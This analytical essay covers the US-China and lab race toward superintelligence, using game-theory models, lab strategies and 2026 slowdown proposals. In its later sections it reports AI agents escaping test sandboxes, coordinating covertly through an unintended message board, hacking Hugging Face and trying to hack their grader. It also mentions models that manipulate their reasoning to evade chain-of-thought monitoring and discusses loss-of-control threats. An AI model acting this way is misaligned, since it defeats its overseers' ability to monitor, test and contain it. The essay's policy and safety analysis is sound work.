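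Domination is more likely with AI than it was with the bomb, for three reasons. A lab can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has, while bombs needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years to produce in quantity. AI can also speed up its own development, whereas the bomb did not help physicists invent the next weapon. Perhaps most importantly, an AI might disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone, so the moral and political objections that restrained American leaders in the 1940s would carry less weight.

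Other differences suggest that a lead in AI would give a country less power over its rivals than the atomic bomb gave the United States. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons before 1949, but China and Russia could today. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, but it still had to build its own reactors and bombs, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb could do, but a government that claimed its AI could disarm its enemies would have to prove it, probably by trying to disarm them.

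The ability of today's rivals to retaliate matters most. Until an AI can remove that ability, the leader is in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. If an AI could remove it easily and without bloodshed, the leader would be in a much stronger position, and American restraint in the 1940s would be a poor guide to how the leader would act.

### Whether the winner stays in charge

Unlike atomic bombs, a superintelligence might not do what its owners want, and a state that cannot control the system has not won anything, however far ahead it is. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The accusation is only partly fair, because Amodei makes control an explicit condition when he says that China could dominate democracies if its projects avoided those risks.

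Developers have imperfect control over today's AI systems. They reward a model for what it does, largely without knowing why it does it, and frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on two incidents from 2026 as evidence that AIs sometimes knowingly break rules: a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither incident shows that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but it would be odd to assume that making AI more capable will also make it controllable.

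Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is self-defeating. They grant its main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. From these assumptions, they derive three dangers that a state would have to survive to win.

The first is war between great powers. A rival that understands what superintelligence would do has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but the energy, chips and people it needs would be hard to conceal. Rivals might also hold off if they thought they could win, but that requires a race too close to leave time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can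 steal the research keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

Loss of control is the second danger. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its owner. Katzke and Futerman also think that control would be more likely to fail under the conditions that make a decisive advantage possible. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Control methods that worked on last month's system might then fail on this month's, and a race would push researchers to work on capability instead of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probability of losing control, but their argument means that anyone who expects progress fast enough to give one developer a decisive advantage should not also count on having plenty of time to make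 the system safe.

The third danger is to the winner's own political system. An AI that can overpower foreign armies can also overpower domestic opponents, so whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or a small group of officials, could stage a coup far more easily. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would do so only if its developers had built it to, and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to demand that. Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese dictator with robot police and perfectly loyal AI could never be overthrown, but the same technology would also work for an American one.

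Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a long lead would let the United States slow down and deal with these problems. Such a lead helps with the second danger and perhaps the third, but it makes the first worse, since a rival with no hope of catching up has the most to gain from an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against someone who expects nuclear deterrence to survive. If deterrence did survive, a rival would have much less reason to start a war over AI, but the United States would also have much less reason to race.

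## Whether racing is rational

Even if the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, racing to build it might still be a mistake. Some country would probably still gain that dominance at a slower pace. Racing improves a country's chance of being first but also raises the chance of catastrophe. If its rival races as well, both face the extra danger and neither is more likely to be first.

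Therefore, even when the prize is huge, whether to race also depends on how much better it is to come first than second, how much racing raises the odds of coming first, how much danger racing adds, and what the rival will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who favor racing usually picture the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Promising each other to keep silent wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

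In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. A promise of restraint can work because neither side wants to break it as long as it believes the other will keep it.

A simplified example shows the difference between the two. Two equally capable countries each choose to pause or to race. Pausing means taking the time to make the system safe, so one of them still wins eventually if both pause. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. If either country races, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. Each country wins half the time if both make the same choice, and a country that races alone always wins.

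Suppose first that W is 1, so the winner takes everything and a safe loss is worth 0. The payoffs are then:

- If both pause, each gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- A lone racer gets 0.85 − 0.15C, and the country that paused gets −0.15C.
- If both race, each gets 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C.

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as far below losing as winning is above it. Each cell gives country A's payoff first and country B's second:

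| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.275, 0.275 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, it becomes a trust dilemma:

| C = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.60, 0.25 |
| **A races** | 0.25, −0.60 | −0.175, −0.175 |

If a rival pauses, racing is better than pausing too only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, or C is below about 2.3. If W is 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps because the winner's medicines and technology spread. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.65 to each country, and the threshold for C falls to about 1.3. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore makes restraint easier, even if the prize is just as large.

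Above the threshold, "all pause" and "all race" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Which one results depends on what the countries believe about each other. If W is 1 and C is 4, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause. If C is 10, 27% is enough.

If one government is optimistic and puts C at 1, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival then does better by racing too, even if it puts C at 10. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this implies that a catastrophe would be no worse than losing, which would put C at zero.

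The example is very sensitive to the 15% figure. With a 5% risk, C has to exceed 9 before a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival, while with a 30% risk, 0.7 is enough. Two people who agree on the prize and on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about racing only because they estimate the risk differently.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which favors joining a race. If the risk is 25% when both race, because each has less time for safety, then pausing is better whenever C is above 3.75, even if the rival is certain to race.

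### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

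A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has three versions: no team knows anyone's capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the equilibrium give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

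| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first row shows most clearly why information does harm. Suppose two bitter enemies know nothing about their capabilities. If one of them cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and it now loses 1% of those wins, which is the same half point, so it has no reason to reduce its safety.

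If capabilities are public, the leader can see how far behind the other team is. Disaster is no worse for the follower than defeat, so it would drop every precaution if that would win the race. The leader can therefore stay ahead only by lowering its own safety level to the size of the capability gap. If the gap is 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take risks because they know they are weak.

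Today's frontier labs resemble the public version, at least for models they have released, since benchmarks show everyone how close the race is. But public information can be less dangerous than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. A government can use inspections to check whether its rival is keeping a promise, which is different from learning how close the rival is to finishing, though inspectors might well learn both.

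In the model, having fewer competitors lowers the risk in most situations. When nobody has any information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%. But when teams have private information and skill matters enough, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

### How the capability gap changes the choice

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), one country can be ahead of the other, and a country that races can still lose to a more careful one. The model otherwise works much like the simplified example, including the 15% risk. The paper bases that figure on surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of similar gravity. The 15% is a reasonable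 reading of those surveys rather than a measurement of the risk.

The model produces four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, it is stable for both sides to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races, because the follower sees a small window to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be too bad for racing to be worth the risk.

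Which world the countries are in depends on C, the gap between them and how uncertain the contest is. With W at 1 and fairly little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the model's notation), the formulas give:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
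| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A race is hardest to escape when the competitors are close. Between equals, mutual racing remains stable until C reaches 8.9, compared with 1.4 when the gap is wide. A clear leader can then be careful, because it would probably win anyway. But if it pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning drops from 88% to 62% and the follower's rises from 12% to 38%. The follower will therefore race unless C is above 3.6.

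Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes restraint easier, because it makes a head start or a sprint less likely to decide the outcome. If this uncertainty, σ, doubles to 0.2, equally matched rivals are in the Trust world once C passes 0.8 and in Safe Harmony once C passes 2.2. Confident claims that a lab knows exactly how to reach superintelligence therefore make a pause harder to sustain.

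Roussel and colleagues think governments may be moving towards conditions in which a pause is possible. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is decent evidence that the public has become more worried, but weak evidence about the US government, because Trump revoked another of their examples, Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the seven coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

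The mutual "moratorium" in the model is also more attractive than many real ones would be, because one side still gets a safe superintelligence at the end. If a ban lasted indefinitely, neither side would get one. If such a ban were worth 0.2 to each country rather than 0.5, the value of C at which a country would rather keep the ban than break it would rise from 2.3 to 4.3 in the simplified example.

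### RAND's neutral model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to describe the race without taking a side on how dangerous AI is. In their RAND model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated speed. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A*, and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with a probability *x* of less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

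Against a baseline rival, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and it costs *c*. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and in a trust dilemma, which the RAND team calls a coordination game, if the cost is larger than the gain.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2. A country gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 by accelerating, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below 24. Now suppose AGI is worth ten times as much to the winner, but its benefits spread so widely that the second country does almost as well, with A at 1,000 and B at 950. Racing is now less attractive even though the prize is bigger, because the gap between first and second place has shrunk to 50 and the gain from accelerating has fallen to 0.3 × 50 = 15.

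Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning something along the way from the AI they already have. With a gain of 24 and a cost of 10, the temptation to accelerate is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will stick to the baseline only if doing so earns it at least about 1.6 more per round than accelerating (14 × 0.1/0.9). If the chance is 50%, the baseline has to earn it at least 14 more per round. Restraint is therefore harder when countries believe AGI is close.

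A country could also promise restraint and threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival does. This can work if both sides benefit more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration and AGI is probably still far away. But today, whoever accelerates probably also earns more in the meantime, since better models bring in customers. That makes restraint harder than it is in the one-round game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a more recent RAND model, also treats the race as repeated interactions between the United States and China, in which accumulating risks can create the conditions for cooperation.

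### Who bears the catastrophe

In all three models, a catastrophe hits everyone equally. They differ in how bad it can be and what causes it.

| Model | Cost of a catastrophe | What determines the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team gets 0, the same as when a bitter enemy wins | The winner's safety level |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both countries get −C, which can be far worse than defeat | Whether the winner raced |
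| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries pay *c* | Whether either country accelerated, even if the careful one wins |

The last column matters a great deal for a country whose rival is already racing. In the RAND model, the rival's racing has already done the damage, so accelerating adds no further harm and the country should always do it. No realistic set of values makes restraint the only stable outcome. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful country prevents the catastrophe if it wins despite its caution. Between equals in the table's first row, this happens 18% of the time, which makes pausing worthwhile even against a racer if C is large enough.

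The better assumption depends on the type of catastrophe. The winner's precautions probably matter most if the danger is that a superintelligence escapes its makers' control. But a war or the misuse of a widely available model can also result from a losing country's haste.

None of the models covers a country that expects to escape the harm. Abraham and colleagues mention that a country might be able to push more of the risk onto others, and such a country would be more willing to race than its rivals. No country could shift the risk of human extinction this way, but one might shift the risk of a cyberattack or a regional war.

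### Why even the winner might lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They grant at first that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Their main argument concerns the other consequences for the winner.

They list five possible catastrophes: misaligned AI taking over, people misusing an obedient AI, a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI as competition pushes people to rely on it. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers overlap with these. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. If, for illustration, the five were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so a winner could handle each danger fairly well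 and still not be safe.

Several of the dangers also need political solutions, which take time. Better AI can't by itself persuade a losing country to accept its position or give a legislature the public debate it needs. Racing leaves less time for these solutions and encourages secrecy, which makes public scrutiny harder.

The strongest argument for racing is that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and to use as a researcher, so a slower race would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that tests are of little use to a developer who cannot stop when they reveal a danger. They add that if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. This reply is convincing as long as people set the pace of safety research. It is less convincing if AI systems do most of that research and it speeds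 up with AI progress, though a racing lab would be tempted to use those systems to improve its next model instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their argument changes the game by revising the payoffs step by step:

| Outcome for a country | Starting point | After counting the risks | After doubting that the winner dominates | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
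| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival who holds back, and the last is a trust dilemma. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. When the risks are added, the value of racing alone stays at 4, although a lone racer runs many of the same risks. In this respect, the argument understates the case against racing.

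But in every column, a country whose rival races is better off racing too, because 1 and 2 are both more than 0. The table therefore shows that a country should try hard to avoid a situation in which everybody races, and that this may be possible, but it doesn't show that racing is always a mistake.

### If the rival is certain to race

The obvious reply is that China, or the United States, will race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would count against racing even in that case. But this is a reason not to race only if joining the race makes extinction more likely. In the RAND model it doesn't, so even a country that fears extinction above all loses nothing by joining.

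Their main answer is that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that acts on it can make it come true, because starting to race gives the other country a reason to follow. In 2025 they didn't think a real race to AGI was under way, because governments invested relatively little, researchers moved between labs and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Spending has grown enormously since then, so the first reason is weaker now, but Chinese labs still release strong open-weight models.

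Critics of a pause point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues report. His announcement shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to race at any cost. Judging by what officials say in public, China has better evidence that the United States is racing than the United States has that China is.

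### If nobody can verify an agreement

A country that wants to pause might still refuse because it couldn't tell whether its rival was cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect frontier development to keep needing large data centers, which are relatively easy to monitor, although more efficient algorithms could change that. Inspections might also reveal trade or military secrets. There are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement, apart from familiar tools such as severe economic sanctions. Contributors to the Perry World House collection also see limits to what traditional arms control can do about AGI.

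Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the simplified example with C at 1, a country that cheats without being noticed gets a payoff of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for keeping the agreement. If its rival notices in time and joins the race, the cheating country gets 0.275. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement once the chance of timely detection is above about 47%. Inspections that meet this threshold could make restraint stable even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, and sanctions would lower the threshold further.

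Verification would work much better in a slow race than in an intelligence explosion, because it deters secret projects only if rivals can detect them in time to respond. If AI improves as fast as some researchers expect, a rival that notices a secret project three months late might never catch up. In that case, even excellent inspections would not deter anyone.

### If a careful country could beat a reckless one

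The best argument for racing is that it could make the world safer if a more reckless rival would otherwise win. Suppose a rival is certain to race, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it wins but 15% if an equally capable, more careful country wins. If the careful country pauses, the risk is 40%. If it races and wins half the time, the risk is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40%, or 27.5%. Even someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would then want the careful country to race.

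This argument is valid, but both sides can use it. If each country believes it is the careful one, both will race, thinking they are reducing the danger. The figures also depend on the careful country staying careful and not making its rival more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader gives up more safety as a follower gets closer.

Aschenbrenner's version, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, avoids part of this problem. He agrees that a tight race would be the most dangerous case, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. He therefore wants democracies to build a lead long enough to let them slow down.

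The models support Aschenbrenner's view that a wide lead is valuable. In the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety level until it reaches 1, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear leader is more willing to pause. But a country that races to get such a lead creates the tight race he fears if its rival keeps up. The American lead over China is a few months, and the gaps between the top American labs are even smaller. Neither is obviously wide enough to allow much caution.

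### Keeping options open

In 2026 RAND proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which does not commit the United States to racing or to pausing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes it in *Import AI 473* (2026). Because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go, the country should spend money now so that it can still choose later. RAND describes seven basic strategies that it might need:

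| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programs |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, independent testing and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
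| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or, if necessary, destroy foreign programs |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Let markets, competition and rapid testing produce safety as a by-product |

The right choice depends on five unknowns: how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people can live stably alongside it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether technology controls can stop a program that others object to. For example, a moratorium looks sensible if the danger is close and countries can agree to hold back. The case for seeking dominance is stronger if they can't agree but one of them could gain a decisive advantage.

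In the meantime, RAND recommends investing in AI safety, monitoring computing power at home and abroad, developing technology to verify agreements, modernizing the security services and planning for emergencies. Other RAND researchers take a similar approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself more resilient and avoid disaster however fast AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that would keep competing countries stable enough to adapt.

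Much of this is worth doing whichever way the five unknowns turn out, especially developing verification technology. But not all the options are compatible. To keep dominance available, the United States has to stay at the frontier, and to Beijing this would look much like racing. In a trust dilemma, that could rule out the cooperative options. Options also expire, since a moratorium on building superintelligence is useless once somebody has built it. Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy anyway, and compares it to a driver who spends everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

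### Why firms have more reason to race

The three models assume that every player suffers fully in a catastrophe. This is roughly true of a country, though less so of its leaders, who may care more about the next election than about a disaster in ten years. It is usually false in financial terms for a company's shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested.

In a winner-take-all market with two equally capable firms, a firm's investors lose the same stake whether it loses the race safely or its AI causes a catastrophe. For them, C is therefore zero, however much damage everyone else suffers. In the simplified example, racing against a firm that pauses raises their chance of winning from 50% to 85%, and racing would remain profitable until the risk of catastrophe reached 50%. Financially, ordinary investors behave like the bitterest enemies in Armstrong and colleagues' model, for whom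 disaster is no worse than defeat.

The same limit applies to smaller disasters. If a company with $50 billion in assets causes $500 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses from the company. They, their insurers or taxpayers bear the rest.

In the worst case, investors would die along with everyone else. Founders and employees may care a great deal about that. But a single shareholder who sells because of the danger hardly changes it, since somebody else buys the shares. A large pension fund invested across the whole economy has a better reason to object, because a disaster would damage most of its other investments too.

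Firms have one advantage over countries. A government can require all the companies in its territory to take the same precautions, or to carry insurance against the harm they might cause, so that a careful firm doesn't lose to a careless competitor. No authority can impose such requirements on both the United States and China.

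## Why labs race and why their leaders ask for a slowdown

Money alone could explain why the labs race, but their founders usually give other reasons. Several say they joined the race because they feared who else might win. In the second half of 2026, some of these founders began to argue that everyone, including their own companies, should slow down.

### The reasons labs give

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to keep Google from being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later the founders were arguing over who would control the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the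 head of DeepMind, but did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk later founded xAI, so the effort to prevent one company from controlling AGI added competitors to the race.

Altman and Brockman still hold a version of this view. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

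Anthropic's main reason is to influence how others build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company builds AI carefully and competition pushes the others to do the same. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to hire the same people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made the difference. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it.

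Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. This is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, Anthropic's idea of the top is still far too dangerous. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, so it is a reason to stay close to the frontier rather than to lead.

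Anthropic also argues, in its scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI so that they, and not authoritarian governments, shape its rules and norms. Pachocki, at OpenAI, argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves against other AI, for example by securing computer networks before hostile agents can break into them. He considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

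Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a reason for racing that sounds more like ordinary business. In a September 2025 interview, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

Labs also race for revenue, staff and investors. A lab with a weak model loses customers, and without their money it can't buy as many chips or hire as many researchers, which makes its next model weaker too. These commercial motives usually lead a lab to act the same way as its nobler ones would, so its behavior doesn't show which matter more. The two conflict when safety requires extra money or time.

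### Which reasons need the dominance claim

The fear that one rival will control AGI depends heavily on the claim that the first lab to reach superintelligence will dominate. If the other labs had stayed a few months behind Google, AGI would have given Google an excellent product rather than a dictatorship. The fear also depends on the winner being able to control its system. Someone who doubts either premise has much less reason to found a rival lab.

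Anthropic's race to the top works better if the first lab to reach superintelligence would not dominate. Its rivals' hiring practices and published safety methods matter much only if those rivals will also build powerful systems, and Amodei imagines a world with "a sizable number of actors" who can. Pachocki's defensive argument likewise assumes that attackers will have AI good enough to be dangerous, which is more likely if leads are short.

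Zuckerberg's argument requires at most a large first-mover advantage, not world dominance. Suppose an extra $200 billion of spending lowers Meta's chance of missing out on superintelligence by 10 percentage points. The spending is then worthwhile if missing out would cost Meta more than $2 trillion ($200 billion / 0.1), which is the value of a very large company.

The argument that democracies must lead in AI has a strong version and a weaker one. Amodei's warning that China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily depends on the strong version, in which a lead in AI can bring dominance. The weaker version is that democracies must lead to shape rules and norms, which requires much less, perhaps only the most widely used models and a seat at the negotiations. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and the two versions need different answers. A six-month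 lead in general-purpose models may be enough to influence technical standards, but it would not enable a country to disarm a nuclear power.

Most of the labs' reasons for racing would therefore still hold even if the first to reach superintelligence would not dominate. But they would then justify only keeping up with the frontier, which leaves more room for caution than a race in which second place is worthless.

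### OpenAI's pauses and the calls to slow down

The change of tone followed a security incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped from their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that had learned to communicate through a message board not intended for them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were trying to hack the program that graded their work.

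OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Engineers used the time to strengthen the test environments and extend monitoring of models in training. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

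A second reason for the pause was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. It defined the critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model to date, with stronger safeguards. The pause had delayed some of the company's work, but it did not keep the model off the market for long.

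In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". One reason he gave was that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading their chains of thought, is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can now do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

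The words "for much longer" left OpenAI free to continue at full speed for a while. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* noted that the essay announced no immediate slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* said that on the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organization now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

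Six days later Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). Amodei had changed his mind since January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

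Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the Hugging Face incident what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

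The essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

OpenAI stopped again on September 20, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on its rivals stopping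 too.

### What Anthropic does alone

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turned the plan into legislative proposals and added several voluntary steps. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them employee-like access | The same at every frontier lab |
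| Using a new model to build a better one | Waits 14 days | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Training | Delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | No training above set capability levels without matching gains in safety |
| Release | Holds back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Testing by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release |

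The statistician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. On the same assumption, the longer waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. By Amodei's own standard, then, the voluntary waits are far too short.

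Even 84 days probably overstates the delay, because Anthropic can keep doing capability research with its older models during the wait. If a new model would double the speed of that research, 14 days without it sets the company back only seven days. Researchers can also use the new model for safety and security work from the start, which is a better argument for the wait than the delay it causes.

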